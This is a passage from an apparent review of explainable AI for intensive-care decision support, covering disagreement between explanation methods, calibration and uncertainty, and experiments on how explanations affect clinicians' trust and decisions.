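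The researchers also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Conflicting explanations like those Rahman and colleagues showed to Australian ICU staff are not unusual, and a nurse has even less basis for choosing between them than these specialists do.

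Explanation methods also disagree in smaller medical examples. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, LIME and a Shapley method shared between one and four of their top five inputs, depending on the model and the stage of the disease. Retraining a model on differently balanced data can also change the explanation. For one lung cancer patient in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, LIME gave age a weight of 0.15 when the training data contained equal numbers of patients with and without the disease, and 0.01 when the data kept their natural proportions.

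*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested what happens when developers sort exact measurements into bands. With three broad bands, about 5% of the total Shapley credit moved. This reordered the middle of the list of inputs, though the predictions hardly changed. The top three inputs, in the part of the list that clinicians read, stayed the same. A display that shows only rough importance, such as the star ratings in the sepsis system TREWS, may hide some of this instability.

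When explanation methods disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one describes the model better. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on American hospital records. They removed the inputs that a method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction dropped, then did the same with the inputs it ranked as unimportant. With a faithful method, the first drop is large and the second is small. They tested six methods on up to nine combinations of model and task, along with a control that highlighted inputs at random.

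LIME lost to the random control in three of the nine combinations. Shapley values beat the control in all nine but lost to Integrated Gradients in seven. Integrated Gradients moves the inputs step by step from a neutral starting point to the patient's actual values and adds up each input's effect along the way. The test shares a weakness with the methods it evaluates, because removing the main inputs from a patient record also creates an artificial patient. Even so, a method that does not reliably beat random highlighting should not be shown alongside a sepsis alert.

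Fan and colleagues also reject LIME and Shapley values because they take too long to compute. They estimate that explaining all 137,778 of their mortality predictions would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 hours with Shapley values. This is a serious obstacle to auditing the whole model. But Shapley values would take only about eight seconds per prediction, which is probably fast enough for a bedside tool that explains only its alerts.

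### Which change moved the score

ICU staff wanted to know what had changed. For years, developers usually answered this with attention, a component of many neural networks that read data in sequence. It gives each time step a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a model that reads 12 hours of data gives the last hour a weight of 0.6 and the first a weight of 0.02, developers may present the last hour as 30 times as important as the first.

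Attention weights apply to the network's internal summary of each hour, not to the measurements themselves, and in many networks that summary already includes information from earlier hours. A large weight on six o'clock may therefore reflect a blood pressure that fell at three. A weight also does not show whether an hour raised or lowered the risk. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* treats its attention weights only as a sign of where the model focuses.

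*TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (2026) computes how much each of a patient's diseases contributes to the predicted risk of death by multiplying the attention on a hospital visit by the magnitude of the vector that represents the disease. That vector is the same for every patient. So if the vector for diabetes has a larger magnitude than the vector for pneumonia, diabetes will rank above pneumonia in every visit where both appear, however severe the pneumonia is.

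Some of the Toronto team tried a different approach a year after their interviews. In Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, the method, called FIT, scores a new measurement by how much of the latest shift in the prediction it accounts for. In words:

score = (distance from the old prediction to the new one) − (distance that remains when the model gets only this measurement)

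The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no outcome with new risk p and comparison risk q, it is p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). It is zero when the two risks are equal. If a patient's risk rises from 20% to 60% in an hour in which four new measurements arrive, the distance from the old prediction to the new one is 0.38.

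| Measurement supplied alone | Risk the model would give | Distance still left to 60% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 50% | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Blood pressure | 25% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Pulse | 20% | 0.38 | 0 |
| Temperature | 15% | 0.53 | −0.15 |

The breathing rate accounts for nearly all of the rise in risk. The pulse accounts for none of it, and the temperature alone would have suggested a fall. FIT calculates the risk in the second column by using a second model, which has learned how patients' measurements change over time, to fill in plausible values for the other three measurements.

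FIT can also score several measurements as one set. This is useful for lactate and base deficit, and for cases where a combination of values is alarming but no single value is, such as when pulse and blood pressure change in ways that do not match.

The researchers first tested FIT on artificial data, where they knew which measurement decided the outcome and when. On one of the harder sets it scored 0.80 at picking out the right moments, where chance is 0.5 and the best rival scored 0.57. The right answer isn't known for real ICU records, so on records from Boston they deleted the 50 observations that each method ranked highest and checked how much worse the model became. They used only patients whose condition had changed markedly. The model's score for ranking patients by risk of death fell by 0.13 with FIT's choices and by at most 0.10 with any other method's. For a second model, which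 predicted treatments such as ventilation, several rivals did better than FIT.

ICU staff want trends, but FIT scores sudden shifts. If the risk climbs from 20% to 60% in a single step, a total of 0.38 is available to divide among the measurements. If it climbs by two percentage points at a time over 20 steps, the total is only about 0.02, although the patient ends up equally ill. The researchers acknowledge that gradual trends would need an extended version.

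Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, found related problems when they ran 14 explanation methods on a model that predicts circulatory failure every five minutes. The explanations from the FIT method changed erratically from one time step to the next. Those from the Shapley and gradient methods changed greatly between two predictions five minutes apart, although the patient was in circulatory failure throughout. The attention weights of the RETAIN model became large mostly after the failure had begun, which is too late for a warning.

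Yadav and Subbian prefer methods that learn a mask, a filter that keeps the important measurements and blurs the others, with a penalty for abrupt changes. The resulting explanations look much more like a clinical course, and their smoothness makes them easier to believe, which is a drawback if they are less accurate. The evidence for these methods is the appearance of charts for two patients, and a method that penalizes jumps will produce smooth charts even if the model is jumpy. In a later study, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026), one of these mask methods described all five models tested less faithfully than Integrated Gradients did.

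People can also find a clinical rationale for almost any result. *TIMING* (2025), which adapts Integrated Gradients to time-series data, found that lactate was the most important input for some ICU patients whose deaths a model correctly predicted, which makes sense. For patients correctly predicted to survive, the paper accepts low blood pressure as a sign of stability, citing research on blood pressure in general. In an ICU, low blood pressure is more often a sign that a patient needs urgent attention.

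Yeo and colleagues try to replace single values with patterns that a clinician would recognise. Their method searches inside a trained model for recurring combinations of a few measurements over a limited period, and builds a dictionary of them that applies to all patients. Patterns linked to high mortality included respiratory failure and shock requiring drugs to maintain blood pressure. The method described four of the five models more faithfully than the older methods did. Four clinicians gave a sample of 30 dictionary labels average ratings between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5.

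A language model wrote those labels, and when the researchers removed them, the written explanations no longer clearly beat explanations built from single values. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model has enough medical knowledge to write a fluent explanation from any source. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) reasonably argues that a list of contributions is not a clinical explanation, and tests whether a language model can write one that still matches the Shapley values. The same risk applies there, because good writing can make a poor list of reasons sound convincing.

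### How sure the model is

The word "calibrated" has a second, technical meaning. A model is calibrated if its percentages come true: among patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% develop the condition. Consider an invented tool and 1,000 patients:

| Tool's estimate | Patients | Sepsis cases to expect | Sepsis cases observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 70 | 35 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 30 |
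| 60% | 100 | 60 | 30 |

The tool ranks patients correctly, since the groups with higher estimates have more sepsis, but every estimate is twice as high as it should be. A measure of ranking, such as the 0.75 that the Zurich team reported, does not detect this error. Halving every estimate would correct it without changing the ranking. Each hospital needs its own correction, because the same score can mean different things in different hospitals, as the thresholds of the Epic sepsis model showed.

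Calibration is worth insisting on, because without it a predicted percentage can't be read as a probability. But calibration is measured across groups, so a calibrated prediction can still be wrong for smaller groups within them. Suppose a tool correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis. If 50 came from a ward where 40% develop sepsis and 50 from a ward where 20% do, the prediction is too low for the first ward and too high for the second. A tool that gave every patient the hospital's average risk could also be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't show clinicians which patients were at higher risk.

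The Toronto clinicians wanted to know how certain the model's prediction was for the patient in front of them. One way to estimate this is to train, say, ten versions of the model on slightly different samples of the same records and compare their predictions. For a common sort of patient, the ten predictions might all fall between 23% and 27%. For a child with a rare heart defect, they might range from 5% to 60%, with the same average of 25%. The screen would show the same risk for both patients, but the second prediction is much less reliable because it depends heavily on which records the model was trained on. This is the model uncertainty that the Toronto team described. If all ten versions share the same wrong assumption, their predictions will be similar but wrong, and this method won't reveal the error.

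In the first case the remaining uncertainty comes from the data. About one in four such patients will fall ill, and the measurements do not show which. If the lactate is missing, the software can run the model with a normal value and a raised one, which might give risks of 15% and 55%. That range is more useful than a single 25% because it shows the doctor that measuring lactate would narrow the estimate.

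A missing laboratory value may carry information. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data* notes that these values are often absent because nobody thought the test was necessary, so a missing lactate value suggests that staff were not worried.

A doctor can use the range around a score to decide whether to treat now or test first. Mrs Adler's score was 62, with a range of 35 to 80, and her hospital alerts at 50. Because the range extends to both sides of the threshold, it is sensible to get the missing blood test and reassess before treating her for sepsis. A range of 58 to 66 would justify acting sooner.

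Such a range is hard to check, though, because Mrs Adler either develops sepsis or doesn't, and nobody observes her "true" risk. A prediction interval for a quantity is easier to check. If a tool gives a 90% interval for each patient's lactate in six hours, the hospital can count whether nine in ten results fall inside. For yes-or-no outcomes, the nearest equivalent is a tool that answers "sepsis", "no sepsis" or "could be either", with limits set using data from past patients so that the answer includes the truth nine times in ten. That guarantee also holds only on average, so it can fail for unusual patients, and it weakens when the hospital's patients change.

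A tool can also abstain, giving no estimate when its uncertainty is too high, much as the Toronto clinicians suggested. Take the 65 sepsis alerts from the earlier example, of which 16 were correct. Suppose the tool abstains on the 40 least certain, five of which were correct. Of the remaining 25 alerts, 11 are correct, so the share of correct alerts rises from 25% to 44%, but five more patients with sepsis get no alert. How much this harms them depends on the display. If the tool shows nothing, a nurse may take that as reassurance. If it shows "no reliable estimate, few similar patients in the training data", she knows that she has to rely on her own judgement. In triage, that message may be more useful than any list of reasons.

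Similar-patient explanations are also uncertain. If 14 of 50 comparable patients developed sepsis, the proportion is 28%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 42%. A stricter definition of "similar" leaves fewer patients and widens this range. If only ten remain and three of them had sepsis, it runs from 11% to 60%. Correlated tests are a problem here too, because a search that counts lactate and base deficit separately gives acidosis double weight when matching patients.

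### Models that a doctor can read

A transparent model avoids much of the trouble with Shapley values, because nobody has to choose a method for dividing credit among the inputs. If the rule is "raised lactate or raised base deficit, 30 points; low blood pressure, 10 points", the doctor can see that a patient with both blood results raised still gets only 30 points for them.

The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less well. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable. It quotes the philosopher London, who argues that any preference for a less accurate model puts patients at risk. It also reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's reply that opaque models are not necessarily better, and that many owe their results to fitting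 the quirks of benchmark data.

The evidence from ICU data does not settle this, but it supports Rudin more than the objection suggests. Machine-learning models often beat the classical severity scores, but greater complexity does not guarantee better performance. When Yadav and Subbian replaced a model of 1.64 million parameters with one of about 29,000, the score for ranking moments by the risk of circulatory failure rose from 0.90 to 0.97. The smaller model is still far too complicated for a person to read, so this result does not show that a readable model would do as well.

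A small loss of accuracy may be offset if doctors act on a slightly larger share of a tool's correct alerts. Suppose an opaque tool catches 16 of 20 patients with sepsis and an interpretable one catches 15, each with 49 false alerts. If doctors act on half of the opaque tool's correct alerts, eight patients benefit. They would need to act on 53% of the interpretable tool's correct alerts to do as much good. Some critics of London make the more general point that accuracy is far from sufficient to improve patients' health, because people respond to a tool in their own way.

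Readable models can also expose errors that don't show up in accuracy figures. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that learned from data on pneumonia patients that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A tool that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous, but anyone reading the model could see the rule and remove it.

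Models that clinicians can read directly have limits, however. The ICU records that Yeo and colleagues used contain more than 130 variables, and nobody can take in a points table that long at the bedside. A clear model doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. A simplified copy of an opaque model is a poor compromise. If the copy agrees with the original for 90% of patients, for the other 10% the doctor is reading reasons for a prediction that the tool did not make.

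### Whether an explanation can justify one decision

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that present explanation methods cannot supply what clinicians ask for. One of its examples is a heat map on a chest X-ray, which colours the areas that most influenced a model's prediction of pneumonia. The bright area may well be the right part of the lung, but the map doesn't show whether the model responded to cloudiness there, to the edge of the heart or to something no radiologist would consider. Doctors tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for. A chart that lists "lactate, 15 points" similarly leaves them to guess why lactate affected the prediction.

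Ghassemi and colleagues also argue that explanations come with no guarantee of accuracy, so a doctor who checks a prediction against its explanation is checking one uncertain output against another. They accept that explanations help developers find faults and audit a model across many patients, where an occasional wrong explanation does less harm. For decisions about individual patients, they want hospitals to rely on thorough validation, both at the hospital that built the model and elsewhere. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully knowing how it works, because trials show that it is effective.

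The comparison with drugs has drawn the most criticism. Blackman and Veerapen quote opponents who reply that a drug trial's results usually carry over to other hospitals, while a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. One system surpassed eye specialists during training, but poor lighting in a Thai hospital made many of the images unusable. The Epic sepsis model's uneven results across four American health systems suggest the worry is justified.

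An explanation would not necessarily have helped. Blackman and Veerapen argue that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data without any explanation of the output, if the developers publish a description of those people. They are right on this point. A problem like poor lighting should be checked by testing the model in the new hospital, and a heat map is a bad substitute for that test.

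Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) offer a better reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They argue that explanations help people keep control of a tool, and that clinical validation alone cannot prevent them from losing that control. Validation does not give doctors a way to question the tool when it is wrong. This is compatible with the conclusion of Blackman and Veerapen, who oppose opaque tools that act on their own but object that many arguments for compulsory explanations treat every opaque tool as if it made the decision by itself.

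Much of the disagreement is about what "justify" means. An explanation that cannot show that a prediction is right can still give a doctor grounds to reject it. If the tool lists a sedated child's coma score among its reasons, the nurse knows to discount the prediction. For this, the tool needs to show the values it used and let staff correct them and run the prediction again, which is much easier than correctly working out how much each value contributed.

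Suppose the doctor in the worked case finds out that the lactate came from another patient's blood sample. She might subtract the 15 points shown for lactate on the Shapley chart and assume a risk of 35%. But if she runs the model again without the lactate, the predicted risk is still 50%, because the base deficit was also raised.

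## Experiments with written patient cases

An explanation can help a patient only if it changes what a clinician decides, and interviews can't show whether it does. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors written records of real patients along with a machine-learning tool's advice, only some of which comes with an explanation. Some doctors can then judge a patient with the explanation while others judge the same patient without it, which would be hard to arrange on a ward.

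### How far doctors move towards advice

During the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors faced the prospect of choosing which patients would get the last intensive care beds. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) studied this choice in an experiment, reported in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*. Thirty-two anaesthetists and intensive care doctors at the Medical University of Vienna, 21 of them still in training, each had four hours to work through the paper charts of 59 real, critically ill patients. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of survival with ICU treatment, saw a decision support tool's estimate, gave a second estimate, and then chose between intensive care and palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure.

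The researchers told the doctors that two independent AI systems would help them, with one system available for each patient. In fact, both systems gave the same estimate, which came from a points score for COVID-19 patients. The only difference was that one also showed a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced the estimate most. Some of these factors were fictional, and the values in the chart were random.

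To measure reliance, Laxar and colleagues used weight on advice:

weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

If a doctor first gives a patient a 60% chance of survival, the tool gives 40%, and the doctor settles on 50%, the weight is (60 − 50) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, because the doctor has moved halfway to the tool's estimate. Staying at 60% would give 0, and adopting the tool's 40% would give 1. The weight is undefined when the doctor's first estimate equals the tool's, so the researchers left out 72 of the 1,888 ratings. The formula also exaggerates small changes when the two estimates are close. A doctor who starts at 42% and rounds down to the tool's 40% gets a weight of 1 for a change of only two percentage points.

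The median weight on advice was 0.35 without the explanation and 0.31 with it. If the explanation made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in nine (p = 0.115). The researchers had expected the explanation to make the advice more persuasive, not less. They had planned the study to detect a difference of 0.2, so the study is fairly good evidence against a large effect.

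Few of the individual decisions were close to the overall median of 0.33. In 30% of cases the doctor did not change their estimate, and in the rest the median was 0.5. Doctors seem mostly to have either dismissed the advice or moved about halfway towards it. Moving halfway is a sensible way to use an adviser of unknown quality, but it isn't calibrated trust, because the doctor moves just as far towards a wrong estimate as towards a right one.

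Laxar and colleagues also expected tired doctors to rely more on the tool. The doctors sped up, from a median of 198 seconds on the first patient to 152 on the last, but the weight they gave the tool's advice stayed the same. Nor did it differ significantly between residents and fully qualified doctors.

The doctors said they had little trust in the tool, and it moved their typical survival estimate by only 4 percentage points. Even so, a shift of that size could have affected admissions. Doctors admitted about 5% of patients to whom they gave a 30% chance of survival, half of those at 51%, and 95% of those at 71%. On that curve, moving a patient from 51% to 55% raises the chance of an ICU bed from about 50% to about 64%.

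Because the chart was partly made up, the experiment can't show that a genuine explanation would have had no effect. It tested whether the mere presence of reasons makes doctors follow a tool, and in Vienna it did not. Some doctors questioned the factors in the chart, and the researchers suspect that this made them more sceptical. If so, that was an appropriate reaction to poor reasons. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) left out studies with simulated AI because the design of an explanation has to take into account the limits of real models and explanation methods.

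Weight on advice also doesn't show whether the doctors were right to change their ratings. Laxar and colleagues compared the ratings with the tool's advice, not with whether the patients survived.

### Advice about treatment

Several experiments in intensive care use a model that recommends treatment instead of estimating a risk. The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs such as noradrenaline that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Doctors often disagree about how much of each to give.

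*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model works. Its developers divided the records of 17,083 sepsis patients from ICUs in Boston into four-hour blocks, and a clustering method grouped blocks with similar patient measurements into 750 states. The model uses reinforcement learning, a method that learns from sequences of actions and their eventual result, in this case survival or death. For each state, it recommends the treatment with the best estimated result from 25 options, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.

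Nobody can calculate the accuracy of a model like the AI Clinician from old records, because the patients received the doses their doctors chose, not the model's. Developers instead estimate the model's value by giving more weight to patients whose doctors chose the dose it would have chosen. Suppose 1,000 patients were in the same clinical state and 800 survived. If 50 of them got the model's preferred dose and 45 of those survived, the dose looks better than usual care. But those 50 may have been less ill in ways the records don't show. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) reports that critics also point out that the recommendations often differ from what clinicians believe is right. Experiments with the AI Clinician can therefore show whether doctors change their decisions, but not whether the decisions get better.

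Nagendran and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop the AI Clinician, recruited 86 doctors with ICU experience, from juniors to consultants. Each doctor prescribed both drugs for the next hour in 16 cases, the first four for practice. The cases came in four versions, or arms. In the baseline arm, the doctor saw only the patient's data. The peer arm added a plot of the doses that other doctors had given to patients in the same state. The AI arm instead added the model's recommended doses, and the fourth arm added those doses with an explanation.

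The main outcome was how far the doses prescribed in each arm differed, in either direction, from the baseline doses for the same patients.

| Added information | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

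The AI's recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation had no further effect. The researchers also say that AI advice influenced doctors more than peer data did, but this is less certain. They counted a shift in either direction as influence, so some would appear by chance even if the information had no effect, and the published tests compare each arm with the baseline rather than with each other. The peer arm also showed doctors a spread of doses, while the AI gave a single figure, which is easier to follow.

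Doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every arm. The explanation did not slow them down, perhaps because it was short or because they didn't read it.

The explanation may partly account for the result. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for their state. If a patient's sodium and temperature were typical of the state, both could appear in the list, although neither is a reason to give noradrenaline. The list helps to explain why the model assigned the patient to that state, but not why patients in that state should get that dose. Some doctors commented that the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. The researchers also suggest that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded most of the doctors who could be persuaded.

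Recommending a higher dose than doctors usually gave also made their prescriptions vary more from one another, and recommending a lower dose made them vary less. One possible reason is that doses can't fall below zero, so a low recommendation leaves less room to differ. A hospital that hopes to make sepsis care more uniform could therefore make it less uniform by using a tool that recommends higher doses.

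Average shifts don't show how a doctor weighs a recommendation, so Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 ICU clinicians in an American hospital system to think aloud over video calls. Fifteen were senior physicians, three were physicians in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions. The researchers had rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and picked four patients for whom its advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

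For the first patient, the clinician got no advice. For the second, the clinician got a written recommendation, and for the third, a recommendation and a chart of the five variables that contributed most to the choice of state. For the fourth, the clinician got a chart comparing five possible treatments by the model's estimate of their value and how often past clinicians had used them. The clinician then chose whether to increase, reduce or keep the same dose of each of the two drugs.

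Clinicians made the same choice as the AI in about 10 of 24 cases with each kind of display, compared with 8 of 24 when they had not seen its advice. With so few decisions, the study could not have detected a modest effect of the explanations. The recordings were more informative, and the researchers used them to sort the clinicians into four groups.

| Group | Clinicians | Decisions that the advice influenced |
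|---|---|---|
| Ignored the advice | 7 | 0 of 21 |
| Negotiated, accepting some parts of it | 12 | 18 of 36 |
| Accepted it fully when unsure, otherwise ignored it | 3 | 3 of 9 |
| Always accepted at least part of it | 2 | 6 of 6 |

Half of the clinicians negotiated with the AI's recommendations. One decided to follow a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. Another did not object to a small dose of noradrenaline but would have given fluid first and waited a couple of hours. A third agreed with the general plan and was happy to let the AI set the volume of fluid because that was "one less decision". A study that counted only full agreement would record most of these responses as rejections.

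The charts sometimes affected these negotiations. One clinician wanted to restart a vasopressor but switched to fluid after seeing that few others had restarted one for similar patients. Another could not see why a low blood urea nitrogen level should be a reason to give fluid, and went against the AI. Sivaraman and colleagues think the comparison of treatments helped more than the list of variables. The list helped clinicians decide how much weight to give the recommendation as a whole, but not which part of it to accept. This fits the Zurich physician's wish to know the effect of giving a drug.

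Even the clinicians who negotiated tended to trust the AI equally for all kinds of patients. Their trust was far from calibrated, but they could hardly have done better, because nothing on the screen showed which patients the AI was more reliable for.

### What clinicians said and what they did

In these experiments, clinicians' opinions of the explanations did not match the explanations' effect on their decisions. At the end of the Vienna sessions, the doctors rated their trust in the software as a whole at a median of 4 out of 10. In February 2023, eight to fourteen months after the sessions, the researchers asked them to recall how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave the system with the chart 7 and the one without it 4. The advice had been identical, but the doctors remembered trusting it more when it came with a chart of random values. Memories this old are poor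 evidence of what the doctors thought at the time, but a hospital that asked its staff which tool to buy would collect the same kind of impressions.

The doctors were generally aware of the tool's influence. Those who said it had affected them more had moved further towards its advice, with a correlation of 0.81. But their later trust ratings did not reflect that the explanation had made no difference.

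In the dosing study by Nagendran and colleagues, clinicians gave the explanations low ratings for usefulness, with 2.2 out of 5 from doctors in training and 2.0 from consultants. Neither these ratings nor the doctors' attitudes to AI predicted how closely they followed the explained recommendations, and experience had at most a very weak association with this. The researchers conclude that asking clinicians whether an explanation was useful is a doubtful way to measure its effect.

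Sivaraman and colleagues found that clinicians rated the AI higher when it explained its recommendations, but did not behave differently. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 0.8 points more useful when it listed the important variables than when it gave the recommendation alone, and they reported a larger boost to their confidence. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so some of the increase may reflect growing familiarity with the tool. However, clinicians found cases about one point harder with the chart of alternative treatments than with no AI, perhaps because the chart gave them more to consider.

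Clinicians can also prefer explanations that contain no information about the model. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) surveyed 32 American clinicians, 25 of them nurses, recruited through the freelance platform Upwork. The clinicians looked at a model's predictions, based on admission notes, of whether ICU patients would die in hospital. Each prediction came with one of four explanations. Two highlighted words in the note, one using LIME and the other the model's attention weights. The third showed three similar earlier patients, and the fourth gave reasons written by the language model GPT-4.

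Fifteen clinicians liked the written reasons best and 12 preferred the LIME highlights. None preferred the attention highlights, which 21 criticised for marking irrelevant words, including "of" and "with".

Hou and Wang gave GPT-4 the admission note and the predicted outcome, and asked for the three best reasons for and against that outcome. GPT-4 had no access to the workings of the model that made the prediction, so these written reasons, the most popular explanation, summarized the patient's risks. They would have been just as fluent if the model had reached its prediction in an unsound way, so participants could not have noticed a problem with them.

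The similar-patient explanation was flawed in a different way because the software retrieved only earlier patients whose outcome matched the prediction. For a predicted death, it showed three people who had died, even if most similar patients had survived. Clinicians still said that this explanation and the written reasons increased trust more than the highlights did, but it was the one they least wanted to use in practice. The Toronto clinicians likewise saw some value in similar patients, but not in the ICU or the ED.

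The researchers had removed obviously wrong or irrelevant explanations from the examples, so the ratings apply only to explanations that look right. The ratings also don't reflect how good the model was. In testing, it was right about 88% of patients. Predicting survival for everyone would have been right about 90%, but would have missed every patient who was going to die.

Most of the wider literature also relies on what clinicians say. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found ten that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five of the ten studies. In two they could increase or reduce it, depending on the explanation, and the other three showed no effect or no clear result. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that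 a majority of the studies show an increase, which is true only if you count the two mixed results.

All ten studies measured trust through questionnaires, interviews or ratings of confidence. Reported sample sizes ranged from two physicians to 295 participants, and a study of a tool for predicting antibiotic resistance in ICU patients did not report how many clinicians took part. Several positive results came from asking clinicians whether explanations made them trust AI more, but the Vienna experiment suggests that people may answer yes without knowing how they would behave. The reviewers rated the risk of bias in every study as moderate or higher.

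Rosenbacke and colleagues searched the literature in March 2023, before the Vienna study and the two experiments with the AI Clinician came out. Adding these studies to the review would not overturn its finding that explanations often raise reported trust, but it would show that higher reported trust need not lead clinicians to follow the tool more. The reviewers warn that more trust is not always better, and note that none of the ten studies they reviewed tried to establish how much trust would be appropriate.

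### Whether explanations expose bad advice

None of the experiments with ICU doctors could show whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice, because the researchers had no agreed right answer to compare with. Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) did have one. They tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states (*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, a 2024 summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet). The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. They had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

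Each case included a chest X-ray and an AI model's rating of the possible diagnoses. Half of the clinicians also saw the model's heat map of the X-ray. Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs that showed signs of age, such as low bone density. A clinician who looked at such a map would, in principle, have had good reason to reject the advice.

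University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that unaided clinicians made the right diagnosis about 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points, to about 77%, with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and heat maps did not help clinicians recover.

These figures give a rough limit on how much biased advice a hospital could tolerate. If a share x of the advice is biased and the heat maps do not reduce the harm it causes, clinicians gain 4.4 × (1 − x) points from the unbiased advice and lose 11.3 × x points from the biased advice. The gain and loss are equal when x is about 0.28, so a tool whose advice is biased for more than about 28% of patients would do more harm than good, even with explanations.

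The heat maps failed even though they correctly showed that the model was using the wrong parts of the image, so more faithful explanations would not have solved the problem. Jabbour suggests that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means, and perhaps many participants did not realise that colour over the bones meant the model was not basing its prediction on the lungs. Training might help. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, but this experiment suggests that showing the logic to a busy clinician is not enough.

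Rosenbacke and colleagues also review a study in which 41 doctors and pharmacists who made chemotherapy decisions were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the wrong ones. Another study in the review tested 117 internal and emergency medicine doctors and 106 radiologists on chest X-rays. Annotations on the image improved the diagnoses of the non-radiologists but not those of the radiologists, and had little or no effect on trust in either group. An annotation that points to the right spot can evidently help a doctor who might otherwise miss it, but the annotated advice in this study was correct, so the study did not test whether annotations also help doctors detect errors.

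Recent results from outside acute care are also mixed. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing an AI estimate cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding an explanation cut it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant further improvement, and some participants did worse with explanations. Weight on advice, a measure of how far people move toward the AI's estimate, did not differ significantly either (0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them). Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 101 radiologists with advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often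 than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, brought no significant gain. When both the diagnosis and the reasoning were wrong, radiologists followed the first diagnosis on the list 80% of the time, but the step-by-step answer only 30% of the time. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch errors, but radiologists who saw little or no explanation followed wrong advice about as rarely (31%). Part of the benefit probably came from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it did not (75%).

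### What a written case leaves out

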